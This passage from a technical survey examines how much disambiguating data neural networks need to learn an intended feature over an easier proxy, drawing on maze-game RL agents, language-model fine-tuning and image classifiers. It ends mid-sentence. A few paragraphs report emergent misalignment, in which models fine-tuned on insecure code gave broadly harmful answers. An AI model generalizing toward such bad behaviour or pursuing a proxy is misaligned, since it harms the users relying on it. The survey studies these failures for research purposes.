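The share is half with one dish grid, about 86% with six, and 96% with 24. When the cheese and the dish first appear apart, the network's learned response to the dish is D times as strong as its response to the cheese. This calculation leaves out the random starting weights and everything that later layers do, so it can't predict the agent's choices exactly. But it shows how a network can come to favour the dish even though no level rewarded the dish over the cheese.

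The stronger response to the dish probably also slows the correction. A reinforcement learning agent has to reach the cheese to learn that it earns reward. A mouse that is drawn equally to both objects will reach the cheese in many of the levels where the two are apart, and training then strengthens whatever led it there. A mouse that nearly always goes to the dish rarely gets that reward. An easier proxy would then require more disambiguating levels, because the agent has a stronger preference to overcome and also gets less evidence from each level.

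With six dish grids (D = 6) and 200 million steps, ordinary training still misgeneralized at α = 0.1% but succeeded at 1%, so the threshold lay between those values. With one dish grid (D = 1), ordinary training was already somewhat robust at 0.03%, the smallest fraction in the experiment. If that counts as success, increasing the dish grids from one to six raised the threshold at least threefold.

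The single-grid case (D = 1) is peculiar because nothing in the ambiguous levels favours either object. An agent trained on those levels alone might go to whichever object is nearer, or might settle on one arbitrarily depending on its seed. On average, it could then reach the cheese in about half of the test levels without having learned anything from disambiguating data. The smallest fraction of disambiguating levels in this experiment was 0.03%, not zero, so it isn't possible to separate this default score from the improvement those levels produced.

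The experiment establishes the direction of the effect much better than its size. Its five values of D and four of α show that the same small fraction works less well as the proxy becomes more prominent, but they are too few to draw the curve α*(r) or to tell whether the threshold rises in proportion to D, more slowly, or only up to some limit. Three seeds per setting is also few, given how much identically trained agents varied in the experiments on colour and shape.

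Repetition is only one way to make a proxy easier to detect. It gives the network the dish's position directly, at full strength, in every grid. A real proxy might be easier to detect because it is larger, less cluttered, or closer to something the network learned earlier, and no game experiment has varied those qualities while sweeping α.

### What the theorem leaves to the training process

The theorem excludes inductive bias by design, so its condition α ≤ ε is the same for every value of D. But the agents' behaviour depended strongly on D.

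The extra grids probably made training more likely to produce a dish-seeking policy from among those that score within ε of the best. They could also have slowed learning from the disambiguating levels, leaving ε larger when training ended. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because either would increase dish-following at the same α.

The theorem doesn't provide a safe fraction either. It shows that a proxy-following policy is possible when α ≤ ε, but not that a larger α rules one out. As the calculation with L shows, a policy that loses little reward by following a proxy can persist at much larger fractions. A designer also usually can't calculate ε before training, because that requires the best achievable average reward, which isn't known in advance for most tasks.

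### Longer training

Longer training should bring an agent closer to the best average reward and so make it less likely to follow a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish with three seeds. They extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million and measured performance every 100 million.

At α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the 200-million-step mark. The threshold, about 1% in the main experiment, was thus closer to 0.1% for a longer run. A threshold fraction is therefore incomplete without a training budget. In this game, extra training lowered the threshold by up to a factor of ten, about as much as the thresholds for the dish and the corner differed in the main results.

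The extra steps helped less as the fraction shrank. Ordinary training at those smaller fractions still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the study's alternative methods did within 200 million. Nobody ran the long training with different values of D, so it is unknown whether longer training makes up for a prominent proxy or only delays the point at which the agent settles on it.

The recovery at α = 0.1% fits the idea that an agent first gains most by improving its general play. Once it plays ordinary levels well, the rare levels where it goes to the wrong object account for more of the remaining loss. This idea has more trouble explaining the diminishing returns at very small α, which suggest that computing time cannot always replace disambiguating data.

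### Choosing levels by regret

The alternative methods change which levels the agent trains on. They use *regret*, the difference between the best reward that any policy could earn on a level and the reward that the current agent earns:

> regret(π, θ) = best achievable V on θ − V(π, θ)

An agent that follows the dish has almost no regret when the cheese is on the dish and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A method that searches for high-regret levels will therefore find disambiguating levels even if no one has labelled them or identified the proxy.

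In theory, the aim is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, no matter how common disambiguating levels are there. When an agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. Unlike the theorem about ordinary training, this one has no condition on α.

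Real methods only approximate this. The simpler of the two in the study, prioritized level replay, works as follows:

1. It generates new levels from the same fixed mixture that ordinary training uses, runs the agent on them and estimates its regret, without training on them.
2. It stores the levels with the highest estimated regret in a buffer of 4,096.
3. In other rounds it draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates.

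The more elaborate method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on. In the main experiments, the alterations added or removed walls or moved the mouse's starting point, but never moved the cheese on or off the proxy. ACCEL could therefore make more disambiguating levels from one it had already found, but couldn't make one from an ambiguous level.

Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable reward on each level. A practical version uses the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. An idealized version computes the true maximum by solving the maze, which is possible in these games but not in most tasks.

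In almost every case, the methods trained on disambiguating levels much more often than the fixed mixture contained them, and they prevented misgeneralization at fractions where ordinary training failed. In Cheese in the Corner, where ordinary training needed about 10%, all of them succeeded at 1% and some at smaller fractions. ACCEL with the idealized estimate was robust in all three games at every non-zero α, down to 0.001%. These methods took about twice as long to run as ordinary training, at 80 minutes per cheese-game agent versus 40. At ordinary training's speed, a run of 1,500 million steps would take about five hours.

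The exception was ACCEL with the practical regret estimate in Keys and Chests, which did worse than ordinary training. The disambiguating levels have only three chests, so an agent seldom earns a high reward by chance. If the best reward it has ever earned is low, the estimated regret is low too, and ACCEL fails to select the levels that it should.

The dish experiment with these methods is the one that bears on salience. As D increased from 1 to 24, the methods overrepresented disambiguating levels to essentially the same degree, and their agents' performance stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that extra dish grids don't stop the method from identifying high-regret levels, though they may affect how the agent responds to training on those levels.

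This makes sense because regret depends on rewards, not on the input. A mouse that goes to the dish instead of the cheese has the same regret whether the dish is marked once or 24 times. A prominent proxy makes a fixed number of disambiguating levels less effective in ordinary training, but regret-based selection keeps those levels in the buffer and keeps training the agent on them until it stops following the proxy. The nominal fraction α then matters mainly because the method must first find some disambiguating levels.

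When the training mixture contains no disambiguating levels, selection alone can't help. Experiments that varied how ACCEL could alter levels confirmed this. When each altered copy became ambiguous with probability 1 − α, ACCEL did worse than in its main version, which could accumulate copies of rare levels. When alterations could move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0, because it created its own disambiguating levels.

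The method works only if the unusual situations it finds can be used for training and the reward is correct in them. The games meet both conditions by design. The researchers acknowledge that a real reward function may be wrong in these rare cases. If so, selecting for high regret would train the agent more heavily on the mistake.

Selecting levels for low reward instead of high regret doesn't work. In a version that sought the levels where the agent earned least, mazes where walls sealed off the cheese made up about 80% of the stored levels for most mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary ambiguous levels. No policy earns anything on such a level, so its regret is zero, but it was selected because its reward was low. Agents trained this way performed badly even on ambiguous levels.

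### Disambiguating levels that barely disambiguate

In the experiments so far, the cheese could be anywhere in a disambiguating level of Cheese in the Corner. The researchers also tried restricting the cheese to a c × c square in the top-left corner. At c = 1 the cheese is always in the corner, and at c = 13 it can be anywhere. They trained agents with these levels making up 0.03% to 1% of the training levels, then tested them with the cheese anywhere.

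Ordinary training scored poorly for every c. This is weak evidence about the effect of c, because ordinary training needs about 10% disambiguating data in this game even when the cheese can be anywhere, and every fraction in this test was far lower. The regret-based methods overrepresented the restricted levels, and in some cases this was enough for the agent to pursue the cheese in parts of the maze where it had never seen any during training. Most settings had only one seed, so the results for individual values of c are tentative.

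In the earlier maze by Langosco and colleagues, every training level placed the cheese within the restricted region, and the agents still relied on location until the region was large. Training on many such levels didn't make up for the cheese always being near the corner.

A level with the cheese one square from the corner counts as much towards the disambiguating fraction α as one with the cheese on the far side of the maze. But a mouse that goes to the corner and wanders will soon find the nearby cheese and lose very little reward, so it has almost no incentive to change its behaviour.

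## How much evidence do language models need when the intended feature is hard to extract?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made their proxy more prominent by copying the dish into extra input grids. Researchers can't do the same with a feature of a sentence, because how easily a language model detects it depends mostly on pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Instead, they measure how easily a pretrained model detects each feature, then vary the amount of disambiguating data in fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which the model learns a particular task.

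This work began with a puzzle about BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. After being fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. About 10% of the training examples with such overlap were labeled as non-implications, so the data contained evidence against this proxy. A classifier could also recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. Lovering and colleagues proposed that BERT had the information it needed, but that word overlap was easier to extract.

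### Counting bits

A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's representations. A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much data it needed, so Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed scoring probes in bits instead.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the network's representations of some sentences, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The more easily a probe can predict the labels from the representations, the less she has to send. One way to do this, the online code, works in blocks:

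1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block uncompressed. With two possible labels, each costs one bit.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. They have agreed on the starting weights and the training procedure, so their probes are identical.
3. Alice uses the probe to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

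In Voita and Titov's experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling until they reached 100% of the data. The total cost is:

> L = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1, given their inputs)

Here t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. The sum covers every block after the first.

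For example, 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to encode without compression. Suppose a probe for an easy feature guesses at chance until it has seen 16 labels, and from then on gives the right label a probability of 99%. The first 16 labels take one bit each and the other 984 take 0.0145 bits each, for a total of about 30 bits. If a probe for a harder feature needs 250 labels to reach the same accuracy, the total is about 261 bits, almost nine times as many.

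Voita and Titov found a case of this in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech from the model's lowest layer, and another to predict tags they had assigned to words at random. The probe for the random tags was more accurate, at 96.3% against 93.7%, because it could memorize which word had which tag. But encoding the random tags took about 302,000 bits, compared with about 173,000 for the real ones.

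Lovering and colleagues used the online code to compare a target feature with a proxy:

> relative extractability = bits for the proxy ÷ bits for the target feature

A bit ratio above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract than the proxy. The bit ratio is the inverse of r, the salience of the proxy relative to the goal, so the hypothesis that the threshold fraction rises with r implies that it falls as the bit ratio rises.

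Voita and Titov kept the language model's representations fixed when they trained their probes, while Lovering and colleagues let the probe's training adjust the whole network. Lovering and colleagues' bit counts therefore measure how quickly fine-tuning would learn each feature if it were the only one to learn. Unsurprisingly, this measure is informative about fine-tuning on the real task, but that doesn't mean it can predict which feature the model will rely on when both are available.

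### Twenty pairs of features

Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on sequences of ten numbers, using a small recurrent network without pretraining. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2. The initial training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both the proxy and the target feature and half with neither. They then replaced 0% to 50% of these with sequences that had only the proxy.

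When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the data (200 sequences) contained the proxy without the target. The network failed even with a large share of such sequences when the target was that the first and last numbers match.

The bit counts for the hard targets in this test are unreliable. Two of the targets took more than the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels uncompressed. Lovering and colleagues found that the probe had overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes, which raise the count because a label takes 3.3 bits to send when the probe gives it only a 10% probability. The ratios of around 0.001 show that these targets were very hard for this network, but not how much harder one was than another.

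In the main experiment, a model had to classify English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One target feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and one proxy was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the singular "lawyer" in front of the verb, so a model that relies on the proxy misclassifies it. Other proxies included the sentence's length, its tense and the presence of particular words. Combining the proxies with three grammatical rules gave 20 feature pairs with a wide range of bit ratios.

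For each pair, the researchers started with 2,000 sentences and added proxy-only ones at seven rates, of which the lowest were 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% and the highest was 50%. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds. They fine-tuned four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and a recurrent network whose only pretrained part was its GloVe word vectors. The threshold was the lowest rate at which a model's F-score, which is 1 for perfect classification, exceeded 0.99.

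They measured the relationship with Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and is −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. In a later summary of the work, Lovering also compared the bit ratio with each model's average test score, where a positive correlation supports the hypothesis.

| Model | Bit ratio against threshold | Bit ratio against average test score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
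| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| GloVe | −0.58 | 0.14 |

The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the proxy, the less evidence the pretrained models needed. For pairs with a high ratio of target to proxy extractability, they learned the target feature even when the training data gave no reason to prefer it. In most cases this ratio predicted behaviour better than the extractability of either feature alone. An alternative measure based on the probe's loss curve gave correlations of −0.56 to −0.81 for the four pretrained models, so the result didn't depend entirely on measuring extractability in bits.

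GloVe fits less well because it learned only 11 of the 20 pairs, and most pairs needed a rate of 50% regardless of their bit ratio. T5 needed more evidence than the other pretrained models, perhaps because the researchers gave it a classification layer instead of having it answer in text, as it had in pretraining. The amount of evidence a model needs therefore depends on more than the bit ratio, even among models that know the grammar.

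Lovering and colleagues say that they haven't established cause. The 20 pairs differ in their words and structures as well as in their bits, and they didn't make any feature easier to extract while keeping the sentences the same. The dish experiment did this, though with a far simpler input. The threshold estimates are also coarse, because a pair that failed at 1% and succeeded at 5% could have a threshold anywhere in between.

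### The same test with reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with rewards instead of labels. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was given the beginning of a film review and wrote the next 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). A separate model scored how positive the text was. GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature, and for negative text if it didn't.

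The features came from short prefixes added to the reviews. In one task, the target was the word "film" instead of "movie" and the proxy was the article "A" at the start. The experiments varied p, the share of training prompts that contained only the proxy. The rest were split evenly between prompts with both features and prompts with neither.

| Task | Target feature | Proxy | Proxy bits | Target bits | Bit ratio | Evidence needed (p) |
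|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `whitespace_count` | even number of spaces near the start | hyphen at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| `score` | high rating out of ten | the word "review" after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| `film_vs_movie` | "film", not "movie" | "A" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| `#_second` | dollar sign | hash sign before it | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | none |
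| `$_first` | dollar sign | hash sign after it | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | none |
| `-_start` | hyphen at the start | even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | none |

"Evidence needed" is the share of proxy-only prompts in the training set at which the model earned high reward on such prompts. Out of 24,576 training prompts, the model needed about 250 proxy-only prompts for the film task, about 1,200 for the rating task and about 12,300 for the space-counting task. This order matches the extractability hypothesis. When the target was easier to extract than the proxy, the model needed no disambiguating prompts.

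The size of the effect is much less certain. The bit ratios for the film and rating tasks are 0.65 and 0.57, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 over five probe runs. The tasks' thresholds differ fivefold, but the gap between their bit ratios is about as large as the measurement noise. A curve through these points would also depend heavily on the space-counting task, which was designed so that the model could hardly detect the target.

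Bit ratios from different setups aren't comparable either. Cruz and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small transformer on Lovering and colleagues' four number tasks, but with sequences of the digits 0 to 9 instead of numbers drawn from a set of 50,000. The ratios for the three hard targets were 0.29 to 0.53, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the earlier study. A designer therefore can't measure a ratio on one model and use another model's results to look up how much evidence is needed.

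### Rejecting the proxy without learning the target

A model can earn high reward on proxy-only prompts without learning to rely on the target feature alone. For example, it could write positive text only when the target and the proxy are both present. This rule is right on prompts with both features, with neither, and with only the proxy, which are all the kinds of prompt in the training data. It fails only on prompts with the target alone, so adding more proxy-only prompts can't rule it out. The rule is a looser proxy that still fits the disambiguating data, as the upper right area of the maze did in the cheese experiment.

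Cruz and colleagues found mixed results when they tested the models on target-only prompts. In the rating task, more proxy-only evidence improved the reward on these prompts. In the hyphen task, where the target was far easier to extract than the proxy, the model already did well on them with no evidence. In most of the remaining tasks, mainly those with hard targets, the models did not learn to handle target-only prompts even as p rose. They suggest that these models may have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt separately, or may have picked up the wrong feature. In Lovering's number tasks, too, the networks eventually recognized the target when it appeared with the proxy but not when it appeared alone.

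The space-counting result has a further problem. A model that follows the proxy is right on a share 1 − p of the training prompts. A model that ignores the prompt and always writes negative text is right whenever the target is absent:

> p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

The constant rule does better than the proxy when p exceeds one third. At p = 0.5, the constant rule is right on 75% of the prompts and the proxy on 50%. The constant rule also earns high reward on every proxy-only prompt. Cruz and colleagues saw the reward on prompts with both features fall sharply in this task when p was high, and they suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time. The 0.5 in the table is therefore probably the point at which the model stopped using the proxy, not the amount of evidence it needed to learn to count spaces.

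Lovering's threshold is less vulnerable to this, because a model that always gave the same answer would fail on the sentences with both features and score far below 0.99. A model could still reach the threshold by requiring both features, though, because the English test sentences never contained the target alone.

Cruz and colleagues also dropped the training runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. They considered this normal practice because nobody would use a model that fine-tuning had made worse. But if runs fail more often when the target feature is hard to extract, the thresholds describe only the runs that went well. Results were similar with a larger version of GPT-2 and with a variant of the task that rewarded toxic or non-toxic text. The researchers reused the smaller model's bit counts for the larger one, so that comparison doesn't test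 how extractability changes with model size.

### Conflicting results from reading comprehension

Some reading comprehension questions have shortcuts. If a question begins with "when" and the passage contains only one date, a model can answer without understanding anything else. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) varied the share of such questions in training. When a model called BiDAF was trained only on challenging questions, which lack these shortcuts, it learned to connect "graduate" in a question with "received his master's degree" in the passage, which let it choose the correct date from two. When shortcut questions made up more than 70% of the training data, it learned only that "when" asks for a date. Almost a third of the data had to be challenging before the model learned the harder skill, a large share compared with most of the results above.

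Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) found in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* that the more learnable a shortcut was, the smaller the proportion of counterexamples needed for the model to do equally well on questions with and without it.

The disagreement may come from the different criteria. Lovering and colleagues looked for nearly perfect performance on artificial sentences, whereas Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal performance on two sets of natural questions. Questions without a shortcut may be harder, in which case the model would need many of them to catch up even if it hardly used the shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues concluded that changing the proportion of counterexamples is not enough to deal with the less learnable shortcuts. The relationship found in artificial data therefore can't be assumed to hold for natural questions, where the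 ease of detecting a proxy is hard to separate from the difficulty of the questions that lack it.

### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

If pretraining determines how easily a model extracts a feature, more pretraining should reduce the evidence the model needs to learn the intended feature. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by pretraining versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and books. They compared these with the public version, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words.

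They built 20 classification tasks by pairing a linguistic feature with a surface feature. For example, a label might depend on whether the sentence's main verb ended in "-ing", but in the training data it also matched whether the sentence contained the word "the". They replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that supported the linguistic feature and contradicted the surface one. They then tested the models on sentences built from different templates, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorizing a pattern.

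| Words of pretraining text | Disambiguating share at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | transition incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | partly won at 0% |

The training sets had about 10,000 sentences, so 0.1% is ten sentences. In one task, where the proxy was title case, ten disambiguating sentences were enough for the public RoBERTa to adopt the linguistic rule. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 sentences.

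The results differed just as clearly between proxies. Most models ignored sentence length and learned the linguistic feature without any disambiguating sentences, so not every surface feature was easier for them than grammar. They strongly preferred title case, and preferred particular words and word order somewhat less. The public RoBERTa was the only model that usually ignored the presence of "the" even when it matched the label perfectly.

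These thresholds are far smaller than the 50% that some of Lovering's feature pairs needed. One likely reason is that Warstadt and colleagues included disambiguating sentences with only the linguistic feature as well as ones with only the surface feature. A model that required both features would misclassify the sentences with only the linguistic feature, so the data are also evidence against that rule.

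Warstadt and colleagues found that the models could represent most of the linguistic features long before they preferred them. When the training data supported only one feature, nearly all the models learned it, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words had trouble with two of the four linguistic features. The researchers concluded that most of the extra pretraining taught the models which features matter, not how to extract them.

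That conclusion depends on what counts as extracting a feature. The control tests measured how well a model classified sentences after fine-tuning on thousands of examples, and as the ELMo case shows, two features can score equally well but take very different numbers of bits to extract. Further pretraining may have kept making the linguistic features easier to extract after the scores had reached their ceiling. Lovering's hypothesis would then explain the falling threshold without a separate kind of learning. Measuring bits in each of these models would help show whether this happened.

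Network size may have changed along with the amount of text in this comparison, because the researchers considered smaller networks for the smaller text collections to avoid overfitting. The 30-billion-word result also comes from a single model, which was trained on news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia.

### Examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, prompts with 16 such examples. In one prompt, every positive review was of a film and every negative one was of a restaurant, so the labels could mean either sentiment or topic. When asked to label cases such as positive restaurant reviews, both versions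 strongly favoured sentiment.

On tasks that involve pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions used the sentences' meaning. Training after pretraining can apparently change which feature a model prefers, though the two versions also differed in their pretraining data.

Next, the researchers replaced eight of the 16 examples with disambiguating ones. The unintended feature then agreed with the label in only half of the examples, no better than chance, so a learner relying only on the prompt would have had no reason to use it.

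The models often kept using a task's usual feature even when the researchers tried to steer them towards an alternative. The instruction-trained version's agreement with the alternative rose from 30.5% to 51.6% on average, which is about what guessing would give, but the increase varied widely between alternatives. Agreement rose from 39.5% to 85.4% when the alternative was whether a text came from a government document or a telephone conversation, and from 34.7% to 35.4% when it was whether a sentence contained a negation.

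Naming the intended feature in the labels sometimes helped more than adding disambiguating examples. When the task was to distinguish government documents from fiction, replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words raised agreement by 66.8 percentage points, compared with 37.3 for the disambiguating examples. The model may have recognized a task it already knew. If so, the number of counterexamples matters less than whether the prompt makes the task recognizable.

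This experiment tested only disambiguating shares of zero and one half, so it can't yield a threshold. It also didn't measure bits, and Si and colleagues note that extending extractability to in-context learning isn't straightforward.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested larger models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, on prompts whose examples either fitted several rules or pointed clearly to one. The models answered more accurately with the clear examples on both tasks, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Each prompt contained only one kind of example, so the study compares α = 0 with α = 1 and doesn't include the mixed prompts needed to find a threshold.

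### Fine-tuning larger models since 2025

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), the closest recent counterpart to Lovering's experiment, trained models on document-based questions, mathematics and instructions, with an irrelevant pattern planted in either 10% or 90% of the data. In one version, every sentence in the affected answers ended with a special word such as "Amen". Two levels so far apart can show whether a more common pattern does more harm, but they can't show where a threshold lies or how it changes with how easy the pattern is to detect.

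Much of the other recent work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history or personal advice. The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". If the broad rule is easier for a pretrained model to pick up, this is another case of a model learning the easier feature from ambiguous data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes, and that researchers still disagree about why models generalize so broadly from such narrow data.

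Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to push training towards a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and was better aligned on general questions. They also found that a model's internal activations on the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. As in Lovering's result, the state of the model before fine-tuning predicts how it will generalize, but activations on test questions do not measure how many bits each rule requires.

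Another approach changes the training method instead of the data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces a technique that finds the part of each training update associated with an unintended pattern and removes it, without labels for the pattern. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, it eliminated the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the performance gained on the coding task. According to the paper's theory, the method identifies the unintended pattern more accurately as its correlation with the task gets stronger, whereas a more reliable proxy is usually harder to train away.

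No known study varies the disambiguating fraction for models of this size, either for planted patterns or for emergent misalignment. Such a study could mix small shares of ordinary, helpful answers to general questions into the insecure code, since these answers fit the narrow rule and contradict the broad one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes earlier findings that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same outputs with a different judge or cut-off, so the threshold fraction would also depend on the scoring.

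## How do image classifiers weigh a feature's reliability against its ease of detection?

Researchers have more control over image classifiers than over language models because they can draw the pictures themselves and choose how often a feature matches the label and how easy it is to detect.

### Equally reliable cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made several features equally reliable to see which one the networks used. Their training images showed a simple shape on a black background, and its colour, shape, size and orientation varied together. One class might contain only small red squares and another only large blue ellipses. Any of the four cues gave the right label every time, so the disambiguating fraction was zero. The test images combined cues from different classes, as in a small blue square.

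The researchers scored each network once per cue, treating that cue as the right answer. With three classes, a network that classifies by colour alone scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because the other cues match its answers only by chance.

A plain feedforward network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer all scored near 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored at chance on the other cues, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. Ten runs with different starting weights gave much the same ranking, whereas maze agents with identical training often had opposite preferences. The task may explain part of this difference, because a classifier has to tell three colours apart, while an agent looking for a yellow line could use either of two colour channels.

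Networks classifying photographs of faces tended to use ethnicity before gender and gender before age when all three fitted the labels. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, so the networks were probably also using some unlabelled cue.

Scimeca and colleagues also estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn that cue alone with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest network they tried. ResNet20 prefers the cues in the same order. Like the probes for language models, the estimate comes from training on one feature at a time, so it doesn't depend on which feature wins when they compete. It combines salience with simplicity, though, because a network needs parameters both to detect a cue and to turn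 it into a label.

When the researchers removed colour from the competing cues, networks relied on size, the next cue in the ranking. A designer who wants a network to use shape might add images in which colour and shape disagree, but the network can switch to size if size still agrees with shape in those images.

Ambiguous data could also undo a network's existing preference. Scimeca and colleagues took networks that relied on shape, size or orientation, disturbed their weights by varying amounts, and retrained them on images in which all the cues agreed. The larger the disturbance, the more the networks ended up relying on colour. Networks that originally relied on colour returned to it even after large disturbances. Disambiguating data early in training may therefore give limited protection if a long run of ambiguous data follows, although ordinary training doesn't disturb weights in this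 way.

### Simple features that crowd out better ones

In these experiments, networks had no reason to prefer shape. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave networks a reason to use the harder features, but the networks still ignored them. This is a different group from the one behind the coloured-sphere game.

Each artificial input had 50 features. One simple feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. In each of the other 49, the two classes occupied five alternating bands of values, so separating them required a function with at least four linear pieces. Any one feature was enough to predict the label perfectly.

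The researchers tested which features a network used by scrambling them. They replaced a feature's value in each test example with one drawn at random from other examples, which broke its link with the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all 49 complex features changed neither their predictions nor their confidence. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide fully connected network did so even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Without the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones from the same amount of data and reached 100% accuracy.

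The 50 features were equally present in the input and differed only in the rule linking each feature to the label, so the experiment tests simplicity rather than salience. A second dataset mixed simplicity and salience by placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard convolutional networks used only the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

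In the experiment most relevant to how much disambiguating data is needed, the simple feature carried no information in 10% of examples, where its value fell in a narrow band around zero. A classifier using only that feature could therefore be right at most 95% of the time. The complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks of six sizes nevertheless relied only on the simple feature and got 94% to 95% of test examples right. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay didn't change this.

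About 5% of the training examples therefore contradicted the best rule based on the simple feature, but this wasn't enough to teach the networks the other feature. The networks were right on 98.4% to 99.9% of their training examples, more than the simple feature alone allows, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions one by one. This is probably why the exceptions weren't enough, since a network can fit disambiguating examples without learning the feature they were supposed to teach.

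Shah and colleagues also found that combining several independently trained networks didn't help, because each relied on the same simple feature. They only conjecture that the extreme form of the effect extends to other data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such work used semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define in them.

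### Setting reliability and ease separately

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability in one experiment. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, z_s for the proxy and z_c for the target feature. Each number follows a bell curve centred on a positive value for one class and on the matching negative value for the other, so its sign usually gives the label. The centre's distance from zero sets the feature's predictivity. The target feature was right 90% of the time throughout the experiment, while the proxy's accuracy varied from 50% to 90%.

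The network never sees these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers:

> x = (a_s × w_s × z_s) + (a_c × w_c × z_c)

Here w_s and w_c are random directions in the 100-dimensional input, and a_s and a_c are the amplifications. The ratio a_s / a_c corresponds to the number of dish grids in the maze game.

Both features are noisy, so a sensible classifier makes some use of the proxy as well. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, the rule that makes the fewest errors possible given how the data arise. They tested both on 900 points covering a 30 × 30 grid of values of z_s and z_c. With the two possible decisions written as +1 and −1, their measure is:

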